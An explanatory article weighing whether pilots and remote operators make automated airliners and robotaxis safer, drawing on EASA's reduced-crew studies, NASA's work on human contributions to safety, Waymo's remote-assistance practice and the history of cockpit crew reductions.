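# Human supervision of autonomous aircraft and robotaxis: does a pilot or operator make them safer?

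## Who is in charge when an aircraft or a taxi runs itself

Airliners and robotaxis both carry paying passengers while software does most of the steering. An airliner has two pilots in the cockpit and an autopilot, which holds or follows a flight path the crew has chosen. A robotaxi drives itself through ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel, and the people who help it when it has difficulty sit at desks, sometimes on another continent. Airlines have used autopilots for decades, whereas Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service to the public only in 2020. Airlines have kept pilots on board despite their longer experience with automation because the two systems divide the work differently, as we can see by following a flight and a taxi ride from start to finish.

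### A flight from gate to gate

At the gate, the pilots enter the route, weights and speeds into the flight computer. After pushback, they steer the aircraft to the runway themselves. In *Autopilot*, an essay for the British pilots' union BALPA, the former airline pilot Hammond compares this arrangement to an automatic car, which saves its owner some work but cannot drive itself to Edinburgh.

Pilots fly almost every airline takeoff by hand. An autopilot cannot engage until the aircraft is in the air and above a minimum height that varies with the type, according to the hobbyist site Fly Away Simulation. On 30 November 2026, however, the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer announced that Brazil's regulator, ANAC, had certified an automatic takeoff system for the E195-E2 jet. This is a first for an airliner, according to *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* (Charpentreau, 2026).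 The system switches on when the pilots push the thrust levers to the takeoff setting. It raises the nose at the right speed and flies the first part of the climb, but the pilots still have to keep the aircraft on the runway centreline. ANAC had to write a special condition for the system because the existing performance rules are based on a pilot raising the nose. Embraer has not said when an airline will start using it. The approval does not cover the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far only proposed its own conditions, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*.

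Once the aircraft is climbing, the pilots choose when to turn on the autopilot. One airline pilot, writing for the training company ATP Flight School, usually waits until about 5,000 feet on a clear day, and some colleagues wait much longer. The autopilot then holds the height and heading that the pilots select, or follows the route they entered. The pilots talk to air traffic control, reset the autopilot for each new instruction, and monitor fuel, weather and the instruments. If an engine fails or a passenger falls ill, they decide whether to carry on, turn back or land somewhere else. At busy times, Hammond writes, both pilots can have as much work as they can handle.

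Pilots fly by hand for very little of a flight. In *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, Barry (2018) used a year of recorder data from a fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 mostly short flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. Nearly 80% of the flights had just four minutes of manual flying, after takeoff and before landing combined, and 95% had less than seven minutes and twenty seconds. Four minutes is less than 6% of a flight of average length.

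On the approach, the autopilot can follow radio beams towards the runway, but in good weather most pilots switch it off a few minutes before touchdown and land by hand. In an automatic landing, or autoland, the autopilot stays on through the flare (when the nose is raised just before the wheels touch), the touchdown and, on some aircraft, the roll along the runway. Hammond says fewer than 1% of landings are automatic, and the airline pilot Patrick Smith gave National Geographic a similar figure in 2013. Pilots have an obvious interest in saying so, but Barry, a researcher at Cranfield University, also says landings are usually manual when visibility is good.

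Autoland is rare partly because it requires working equipment on the aircraft and the airfield, a crew with the right approval, and suitable wind. Controllers also have to leave bigger gaps between aircraft, which slows the airport down. It is useful in fog. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Let George Fly the Plane*, Hammond, an airline pilot, recalls needing it once in real service, at Los Angeles, when the crew could barely see the taxiway lights after landing. Pilots set autoland up from many pages of procedures, practise it every year in the simulator, and stay ready to take over, which Hammond considers in many respects more work than landing by hand. They also taxi the aircraft to the gate themselves.

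An airliner's automation carries out instructions. In a 2019 article, Airbus called such a system automated rather than autonomous because a pilot triggers a prescribed set of actions, such as a landing. An autonomous aircraft would have to respond to unforeseen events without a pilot stepping in. Barry recounts that as early as the late 1940s, a US Air Force crew taxied a Douglas C-54 to the end of a runway in Newfoundland and pressed a button, and the aircraft took off, crossed the Atlantic and landed in England with no further human input. That aircraft had no equipment that could determine what to do if the plan failed, and airliners still don't.

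### A robotaxi ride

A robotaxi does have equipment of that sort, within limits. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual engineering standard for classifying automation in road vehicles, defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the system helps with steering and speed but the driver must stay alert throughout. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising in certain conditions but must take over on request. At Level 4, the automation does all the driving within stated conditions, without human supervision, and brings the vehicle to safety by itself if something goes wrong. No vehicle has reached Level 5, which would mean driving itself under all conditions. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a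 summary of research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The scale does not cover aircraft, but an airliner on autopilot would come closest to Level 2, since its crew must always pay attention.

The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, are the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the developer designed the system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives examples: one system's domain might be traffic jams on freeways, and another's a single neighbourhood in good weather. A company does not have to use the whole domain all the time. In 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months and brought them back gradually from the end of July (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

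A passenger orders a robotaxi through an app, and the car arrives empty. The software chooses the lane, steers, brakes and pulls over at the destination. The average ride in California was 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the software can handle a crossing guard directing traffic or another car swerving on its own.

Suppose the car comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the software cannot determine which lane they close. It sends a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, but stays in control of the car and keeps analysing the scene. An assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras, rewinding it if necessary, and at a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected, then answers. In harder cases the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it. The software checks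 the suggestion against the sensor data, and may reject it or wait. In a video Waymo has published, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The whole exchange takes seconds. The software resolves most of its requests before an assistant answers. If the car has stopped and cannot get moving again, a roadside crew comes to drive it away by hand. If the data link fails, the car looks for a place to pull over. Engineers call this kind of stop a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state a vehicle can reach by itself after a failure.

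Most of this account comes from Waymo. Senator Edward Markey sent American operators questions about their remote staff in February 2026. Waymo described its procedures in detail but treated as confidential how often the advice changes what a car does. Figures from California's regulator give a partial answer. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter at which the remote team helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one for roughly every 200 miles of driving. A robotaxi therefore drives for long stretches without human help but sometimes gets stuck and needs it. Waymo told Markey that its assistants have no part in avoiding collisions, which the software has to manage alone.

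### Pilots, assistants and the people in between

Five human roles recur in this field, and their job titles can be misleading. The roles differ in where the person sits and who controls the steering and brakes.

| Role | Where the person is | What the person does | Who or what steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board | In the cockpit | Commands the flight and directs the autopilot | The pilot, or the autopilot on the pilot's instructions |
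| Safety driver or safety pilot | On board an automated vehicle | Watches the automation and takes over if needed | The automation, until the person steps in |
| Remote pilot | On the ground | Holds legal command of an aircraft with no pilot on board | Usually the aircraft's automation, on the remote pilot's commands |
| Remote assistant | At a desk | Answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a path | The vehicle |
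| Teleoperator | At a desk with driving controls | Drives the vehicle directly over a data link | The teleoperator |

The distinction between a remote assistant and a remote driver, or teleoperator, matters most on the road. SAE International added it to its standard in 2021. A remote assistant tells the vehicle where to go when it cannot determine this itself, so that the trip can continue, while a remote driver takes over the whole driving task. SAE does not count remote driving as automated driving, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021).

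Companies differ in how close they come to that line. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its design rules out remote steering, braking and acceleration. Tesla replied that an operator can take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February had never used it outside training. The safety researcher Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks that Waymo's assistants are still drivers in a very real sense, though not full teleoperators. He has a point, since a person who tells a car which lane is open has made a driving decision, even if the software can reject it.

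An assistant is also not much like an airline dispatcher, who follows a flight throughout from the ground and looks after its weather routing and mechanical condition. Markey had drawn that comparison, and Waymo's head of operations, a former naval aviator, rejected it. Each Waymo assistant handles one request and then returns to a pool, rather than watching a particular car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly one person for every 43 cars, while an airline has two people for every aircraft in the air.

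### December 2026

Robotaxis are now an ordinary commercial service in some American cities. Waymo operated in 14 of them by September, up from six in February (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day. Tesla has run a service in Austin since June 2025. Insurance Institute researchers found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, in data that end in 2024.

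Airliners carry two pilots, as the law requires. Newer parts of aviation have advanced, but less than their promoters expected. Several companies are building electric vertical take-off and landing air taxis (eVTOLs), and had promised passenger service for 2023, 2024 and 2025. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that nobody has yet bought a ticket. No eVTOL has an FAA type certificate, the agency's approval of an aircraft's design.

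The FAA does have a trial programme, now in 28 states, in which manufacturers fly real missions before certification. The programme's first flights with nobody on board took place in late August, when the helicopter operator Bristow flew Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft, in Louisiana. *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (Popa, 2026) reports that the flights used an airport where air traffic controllers direct the traffic.

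Other trials have kept someone in the cockpit. Joby, an air-taxi company, sent an automated Cessna Caravan 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina in September. An operator on the ground monitored the flight, and the safety pilot on board made no control inputs, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026). Reliable Robotics flew another Caravan at Albuquerque in the autumn with a remote pilot in Mountain View, California, and a safety pilot on board. These flights show that the equipment can manage a planned trip. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without a safety pilot, who was there to deal with anything that went wrong.

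There are three views on where the human belongs. Some people, including the pilots' unions, want to keep two pilots on board, arguing that a flight needs people there to handle the unexpected. Others want to take people off the controls because people get tired, distracted and drunk, and a machine that can do the whole job may be safer without someone half-watching it. A third group wants a human in charge from the ground, where one person can look after several vehicles and step in only when needed.

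## The case for keeping two pilots on board

Airline pilots' unions want at least two pilots in the cockpit throughout every flight. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents pilots in the United States and Canada, runs a worldwide campaign called "Safety Starts with Two" with the European Cockpit Association, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the pilots' groups of the three big airline alliances. ALPA's president, Captain Jason Ambrosi, has called the idea of flying passengers with fewer pilots "insane".

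The unions are defending their members' jobs as well as passengers' safety, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it. Much of that argument comes from researchers at NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, who think the aviation industry counts the wrong things.

### What accident files leave out

Investigators study crashes in great detail, but nobody writes a report on the flight where a pilot noticed a wrong altitude setting and corrected it. Jon Holbrook, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, thinks this has given designers a distorted picture of pilots. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null (2023) argue that designers who only have data on human failure will treat people as a source of failure. Their example is Uber, which argued in 2016 that air taxis should move to full automation as fast as possible to be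 safe. A system designed to protect a flight from its pilots may also stop them from stepping in when the flight needs them. Holbrook and Null think flights need pilots to step in far more often than they need protection from them.

Aviation safety managers mostly examine the flights that went wrong. An earlier NASA study compares this with the reverse problem in the Second World War, when the Allies plotted the bullet holes on aircraft that came back to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour should go where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not returned.

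Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, interviewed airline pilots and airport tower controllers about how they handle routine disturbances, then looked for the same behaviour in recorded flight data. In one recording, an aircraft was on course to be too fast at 1,000 feet, and the crew reset the speed in time. In another, the crew avoided the same problem by slowing the descent. The team also mapped where crews at Barcelona airport tested their flight controls on the way to the runway, to see how pilots prioritise tasks.

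Pilots could give specific examples of such adjustments but seldom reported them, because they saw them as part of the job. The industry's reporting systems were not designed to collect them either. The study therefore supports Holbrook's complaint about missing data, and it concludes that any safety estimate for an autonomous system is suspect until someone understands what people contribute. However, it did not measure how many accidents pilots prevent. It also concentrated on individuals rather than teams, so it is of little use for judging what a second pilot adds.

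### 157,000 interventions for every error

Holbrook and his colleagues have put a number on the imbalance. They set it out for pilots in NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in ALPA's magazine, where they call it a thought exercise. It combines three figures from different sources:

- Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. This comes from audits in which trained observers watch crews at work on ordinary flights.
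- Between 2007 and 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every one that ended in an accident.
- Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, a figure whose origin and meaning people dispute.

The first two figures give the number of flights with a managed malfunction for each accident, and dividing by the third gives the number for each accident involving human error:

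0.2 × 629,000 = 125,800

125,800 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000

The NASA team concludes that pilots stepped in to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. If every malfunction that pilots manage would otherwise cause an accident, one flight in five would crash without them. Many malfunctions are minor, such as the failure of a pump that has a backup.

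The result also depends mainly on how rare accidents are. If a better warning system halved the accident rate, the ratio would double to about 314,000, even if pilots did nothing differently. Holbrook's method therefore credits pilots with everything that makes flying safe, including reliable engines and good air traffic control.

Even so, if only one malfunction in 1,000 would have led to an accident without the pilots, they would prevent about 157 accidents for each one that involved an error. The two numbers would be equal only if the share were one in 157,000, though nobody knows the true share. The 20% figure also leaves out storms, conflicting traffic and controllers' mistakes, so in this respect the calculation undercounts what pilots do.

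The harder problem is that these figures don't compare pilots with what would replace them. An airline that removed a pilot would put software or a person on the ground in the pilot's place, and software might handle many of these malfunctions well. Switching to a backup pump, for example, is easy to automate. To know how much removing pilots would reduce safety, we would need to count the malfunctions that were both dangerous and more than software could handle, and nobody has done this. The figures also can't show whether two pilots are safer than one, because the flights they come from had full crews. The 157,000 figure is good evidence that accident files miss most of what pilots do, but it is not an estimate of how many accidents pilots prevented.

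### Two emergencies

People who argue for keeping two pilots often point to particular flights. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, took off from LaGuardia airport in New York and hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls while his first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, tried to restart the engines. Skiles did not have time to finish the checklist, which was written for failures at high altitude. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, long before the checklist called for it, and this kept the flight computers fully powered. He decided he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and everyone on board survived.

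A computer could have done some of this faster. It can instantly calculate how far an aircraft will glide, given its height, its speed and the wind. In simulator tests for the US National Transportation Safety Board, pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway in eight of 15 attempts. In one further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide what to do, and did not reach a runway. An automated system that avoided this delay might therefore have got back to LaGuardia. But it would have had to commit to turning back before anyone could know whether the engines would recover, and an error would have brought the aircraft down in a crowded city.

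Sullenberger's decision to land on the river would have been the hardest part to automate. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes existing systems for single-engine aircraft that guide the pilot to an airport within range after the engine fails. Sullenberger did not trust that he could reach any airport, so he chose a place that was not meant for landing. A designer could include rivers as landing options, but only after anticipating that an aircraft might need one. Automation did help Sullenberger, since the A320's flight computers kept the aircraft from stalling while he pulled back on the stick.

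In the other case, the crew had more time but a much more confusing problem. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, burst a few minutes after leaving Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing, puncturing fuel tanks and cutting wires. The warning computer displayed one fault after another, each with its own procedure, and the pilots spent about 50 minutes working through them. Some procedures called for moving fuel between tanks, but the pilots decided against it because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. Their landing software produced no answer until they revised what they had entered, and then showed that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. After landing, fuel leaked near the hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. The crew judged that the passengers were safer on board than going down the slides,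 so they kept them there until they could leave by stairs, and nobody was hurt.

Automation that simply carried out each procedure would have tried to move the fuel. To do what the crew did, it would have had to detect that its instructions might be wrong because they did not account for the damage. Software might learn to do this, but no airliner in service has equipment that can make such decisions in the crew's place.

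Neither flight proves that two is the right number of pilots. Qantas 32 had five in the cockpit, because a relief pilot was on board, one captain was assessing the commander, and another was supervising the assessment. On flight 1549, one pilot flew the glide while the other attempted the restart, and it is hard to see how one person could have done both. Rescues are also a biased sample, because people remember these flights for the crews' good judgement, and accident files contain many flights on which the crew's judgement was bad.

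### Leaving one pilot alone in cruise

Manufacturers have proposed a smaller step that gives a more direct test of the second pilot's value. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), the aircraft would carry only two pilots, and one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as today's flights. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, which was published in June 2025.

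European pilots may already nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, a practice known as controlled rest. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a new proposal to leave one pilot alone at the controls for much longer, 120 to 150 minutes. The autopilot would have to be on throughout, and the lone pilot would call the other back if there was a serious failure or too much work for one person.

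The researchers ran two simulator experiments. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) describe the first in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. Five crews came to an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. At 6:30 the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew on alone. Two crews completed the full two and a half hours. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that their destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and three minutes later the simulator produced an engine fire.

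The experiment was meant to test sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. The crews with a newly woken pilot reacted about as fast as those whose rest had ended normally:

| Average time from the start of the engine fire | Rest interrupted (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the fire button | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| Released the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
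| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The large difference in the last row comes mostly from one slow crew, and Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step urgent. But one of the three pilots who were woken felt unfit to help, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could.

The pilots who had stayed awake gave at least as much cause for concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. One captain suggested that, in an emergency, the pilot who had been flying alone might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. Some said they had moved about less and made fewer calls than they wanted to, for fear of disturbing their colleague. One slowed his work after the airport closed to give the other pilot time to wake up, and later wondered whether such consideration could lead to unsafe decisions.

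These results are suggestive at best. The researchers had hoped to test ten crews twice each, but in ten months of recruiting they found only five willing to come once. The pilots were unpaid, and the subject was politically sensitive. During the flight, the pilots could not have their usual coffee or snacks. No crew flew the same route with both pilots working throughout, so the fatigue may have come from the early start rather than from being alone. The reaction times may also understate the effects of sleep inertia, because it usually affects accuracy more than speed, and the pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure woke from light sleep.

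### Decisions without a second opinion

The other experiment was about decisions. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews through two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. This time the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. The captains waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar rather than sleeping. To simulate having just woken up, they had to sit for 15 minutes after returning without touching anything or joining in decisions.

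In one scenario, an aircraft flying from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires was passing Portugal when a passenger fell ill. The cabin crew reported that he was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally in a critical condition. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, got worse until the airport closed. In the other scenario, a hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic. The lone pilot called the captain back, and a second system began to fail as soon as the captain sat down. The aircraft was then between Scotland and Iceland with only its electrical backup for the controls.

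Most of the lone pilots could handle the workload, especially in the medical scenario, but their decisions were less reassuring. In eight of the 18 runs, they chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and the crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and discovered the mistake only when the captain went through the decision with him. After the double hydraulic failure, another pilot kept flying towards Iceland so that the captain could take part in the decision. This took him further from the airports in Britain, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible.

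A lone first officer must therefore either decide without the captain, who is legally responsible for the flight, or lose time. The 15-minute rule made this worse, and crews often ignored it. In the medical scenario, five of the nine captains joined in before their time was up. Several pilots thought the rule unrealistic, and a captain would probably not sit quietly through a real emergency.

A second pilot does not always prevent mistakes, though. In another crew, it was the captain who first chose Lisbon after returning to his seat, because he had overlooked an official notice about the airport. Crews seem to have corrected themselves by going through the options together, which is what the unions mean when they say that two pilots check each other. But no crew flew these scenarios with both pilots at the controls from the start, so we do not know how many errors an ordinary crew would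 have made or caught. Niedermeier and Buch say that nine crews are too few to estimate how likely any of these hazards is.

### What a colleague notices

Zon and Roelen combined the experiments with interviews, a large survey of pilots and earlier research, and considered one by one the things that can go wrong in cruise. Much of what they found concerns three things that a second pilot does and current equipment does less well or not at all.

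One job of a second pilot is to notice when the other is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, averaging about 90 seconds. That is slow, but no machine can yet match it across the whole range of problems. A colleague can see sweating, closing eyes or strange inputs, and can ask the pilot a question. Cameras that track the eyes may not work with sunglasses or in poor light. Software could look for odd commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time in cruise. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot could be incapacitated for 14 minutes before the next check, and many cargo flights have no attendants.

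Sudden collapse is rare, but milder impairment may not be. In the study's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure is imprecise because the survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also cite accident data from the 1980s, taken from an FAA document. In scheduled airline service there were 51 recorded cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot landed safely every time. In charter flights and similar services there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. This is not a reliable death rate, since cases on small aircraft were probably recorded mostly when they ended badly. Still, the 51 safe landings are as good an argument as any for keeping a second pilot.

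The second pilot must also be ready to act at short notice. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, and people are bad at judging their own. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people on board have about 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time. Pilots who rest on long flights today face the same danger, but two colleagues are awake at the controls. The pilot flying alone may also need the toilet. Healthy pilots go on average a little over two hours between visits, and the solo period could last two and a half hours. A pilot who could not wait that long would have to leave a half-awake colleague in charge of the aircraft.

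The third job is cross-checking, in which each pilot checks what the other decides and does. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as calculations. For the rest, a lone pilot would have to check their own work, and people easily miss their own mistakes. The researchers found no equipment or procedure that would make up for losing the second pilot's checks.

### How to read the verdict

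EASA concluded that nobody can currently sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots. On its page about the project, the agency limits this conclusion to current cockpits and to what the research could cover. The European Cockpit Association was less cautious and said the finding could not be clearer, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*.

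"Not demonstrated" is weaker than "shown to be unsafe". A jet has an accident about once in several hundred thousand flights, and no experiment with 14 crews could detect a change in a rate that low. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the study's main stakeholders. But manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, such as the one for detecting incapacitation, and Zon and Roelen repeatedly write that they could not estimate how well these would work. The study therefore provides much more evidence about today's cockpits with one pilot in them than about the cockpits manufacturers would like to build.

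The researchers also named specific things that would get worse, and they could find no remedy for some of them. Regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the rules, which seems right when the existing arrangement is so safe. On this evidence, the unions are correct about today's aircraft, but the study could not test their claim that two pilots will always be the greatest guarantee of safety.

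Manufacturers reply that the aircraft would change too. Airbus set out its aims for eMCO in a 2022 presentation, which Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise. The aircraft would detect drowsy or incapacitated pilots, be simpler to operate, give more help with failures, guard against errors and allow for safe toilet breaks. These aims cover most of the weaknesses that the study later identified, so Airbus was evidently aware of them, but evidence that the solutions work is missing.

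Juan-Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association says that the push for eMCO is commercial and fills no safety gap. He is probably right about the motive, since the concept is meant to let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. The savings are less certain. Zon and Roelen expected airlines to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and foresaw economic benefits only if regulators allowed crews to work longer duty periods. They found no sign that regulators would do so. But a commercial motive does not make an idea dangerous. Airlines also saved money when they stopped carrying flight engineers, the third cockpit crew member on older jets.

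### One pilot from gate to gate

The same project also looked at single-pilot operations, in which there would be no second pilot to wake. One person can already legally fly some small business jets and some turboprops with up to 19 seats. Airliners are required to have two pilots partly because more people would die in a crash.

The main difficulty with having one pilot on an airliner is again incapacitation. During cruise, the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady while someone works out that the pilot has collapsed. Close to the ground, detection would have to be almost instant. The aircraft would then have to continue or abandon the takeoff, choose an airport, fly there and land without help from anyone on board. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that an airliner with one pilot must in practice be able to fly itself.

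If one pilot is safe only in an aircraft that needs none, there may be no good intermediate step between two pilots and zero. The remaining pilot would spend most of the flight watching and would make decisions when something unforeseen happened. The Hudson landing and Qantas 32 required that kind of judgement, but a single pilot would have to exercise it while possibly bored and with no colleague on board to object. A helper on the ground could partly make up for this, provided that the data link was secure and did not fail when it was needed.

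EASA has not permanently ruled out either idea, but it wants cockpits to change first. Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had already said so in its January 2025 safety plan. Its rulemaking now concentrates on what it calls a smart cockpit, with equipment that reduces workload and monitors whether pilots are alert, for use on flights that still have two pilots. EASA would consider removing a pilot only if this equipment proves effective on those flights. Embraer is likewise introducing its automatic takeoff system with a full crew monitoring it.

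This is a sensible way to find out whether the equipment works, but a poorer way to find out whether the second pilot is still needed, because that pilot will be on board throughout, catching some of the mistakes that a lone pilot would have had to catch. Holbrook has been asking for those catches to be recorded. Without such records, years of safe flights could do little to settle the question.

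## The case for taking people off the controls

Some engineers conclude from the same flights that pilots are now the weakest part of the system. They argue that engines, structures and instruments have become so reliable that most remaining accidents involve human error. Manufacturers can redesign a part that keeps failing, but pilots will always get tired, overlook things and sometimes misjudge. On this view, the next large gain in safety has to come from giving the pilot's work to machines, as airlines have gradually been doing for a century.

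### What the 80% figure counts

People who hold this view often say that human error is implicated in up to 80% of accidents, the same figure that Holbrook used in his calculation. One common source is Wiegmann and Shappell's (2001) report for the FAA, *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which puts the share at 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents. It cites three earlier studies, none of which focuses on airlines. Two cover accidents in the US Navy and Marine Corps, and the third covers civil aircraft in New Zealand.

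*Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006), a much larger study involving the same researchers, examined 1,516 accidents to American airliners, commuter aircraft and air taxis between 1990 and 2002. The crew or their supervisors had made an error in 1,020 of them, or about two-thirds. The yearly share varied from 58% to 82%. Only 181 of those 1,020 accidents involved airlines. The rest involved commuter aircraft and air taxis, which are smaller and often have a single pilot.

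Human error was "implicated" in an accident if official investigators listed even one error by the crew or a supervisor among its causes, and most accidents have several. Weather, darkness or other physical surroundings also contributed to 58% of the 1,020 accidents. If an engine failed in a storm and the crew then mishandled the approach, the accident would count as involving human error, even though the engine and the storm had created most of the danger.

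Later writers have sometimes narrowed the claim. Wilson (2016), in *Inadvertent Errors*, cites Wiegmann and Shappell's report for the statement that flight crew errors are implicated in 70% to 80% of accidents, but the original sentence was about human error in general.

A high share of accidents involving human error also doesn't mean that pilots are getting worse. Suppose there are 100 accidents in a decade, 50 purely mechanical and 50 involving human error. If engineers cut the mechanical accidents to 10 while the others fall to 40, the share involving human error rises from 50% to 80%, even though pilots make fewer fatal mistakes. Wiegmann and Shappell report a similar pattern over 40 years, in which purely mechanical accidents fell steeply and those involving human error fell much more slowly. They concluded that investigators should study errors as rigorously as broken parts, and did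 not suggest removing the pilots.

The types of error support the case for automation better than the headline figure does. In 43% of the 181 airline accidents, someone made what Shappell and colleagues call a skill-based error, such as missing a checklist item or letting the speed drop. Software is good at preventing many of these slips. But 39% of the accidents involved a poor decision, and decisions are harder to automate. The two groups overlap because a crew can make both kinds of mistake on one flight.

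So the evidence supports the modest claim that people contribute to most accidents and that machines could prevent some of their errors. It does not show how many new accidents the machines would cause, and Holbrook's objection to relying on accident files applies here too.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

The history of the cockpit is a better argument, because machines have repeatedly taken over jobs that people said needed a human. In June 1914, the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat along the Seine near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out onto the wing. Sperry's autopilot detected the tilt with gyroscopes and moved the controls to level the aircraft. Wiley Post flew around the world with a navigator in 1931. He repeated the trip alone in 1933, with a Sperry autopilot, and finished about 21 hours sooner.

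British engineers developed automatic landing largely because of fog. On 10 June 1965, a British European Airways Trident from Paris touched down at Heathrow under automatic control, the first airliner to do so with paying passengers. The Trident's designers gave its automatic landing system three separate channels, so that if one went wrong, the other two could override it.

Meanwhile, cockpit crews were shrinking. A long-range airliner of the 1940s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and navigation equipment replaced the navigator. By the late 1970s, manufacturers were automating enough of the engine, fuel and electrical systems to do without the flight engineer.

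The Air Line Pilots Association resisted that last step. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute, and in July it concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member on the DC-9-80 or on the Boeing 757 and 767, which were still in development. The union accepted the decision, and two pilots became the standard crew for new airliners. The union now says that safety requires at least two pilots, although it had previously said that it required a crew of three.

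This precedent counts against the unions, but it doesn't extend to an empty cockpit. Each time a specialist was removed, two pilots remained to do whatever the new equipment couldn't. Without them, software or someone on the ground would have to do that work. The task force could also draw on experience, because airlines had been flying earlier DC-9s with two pilots since 1965. No airline has a comparable record of flying large jets with one pilot or none.

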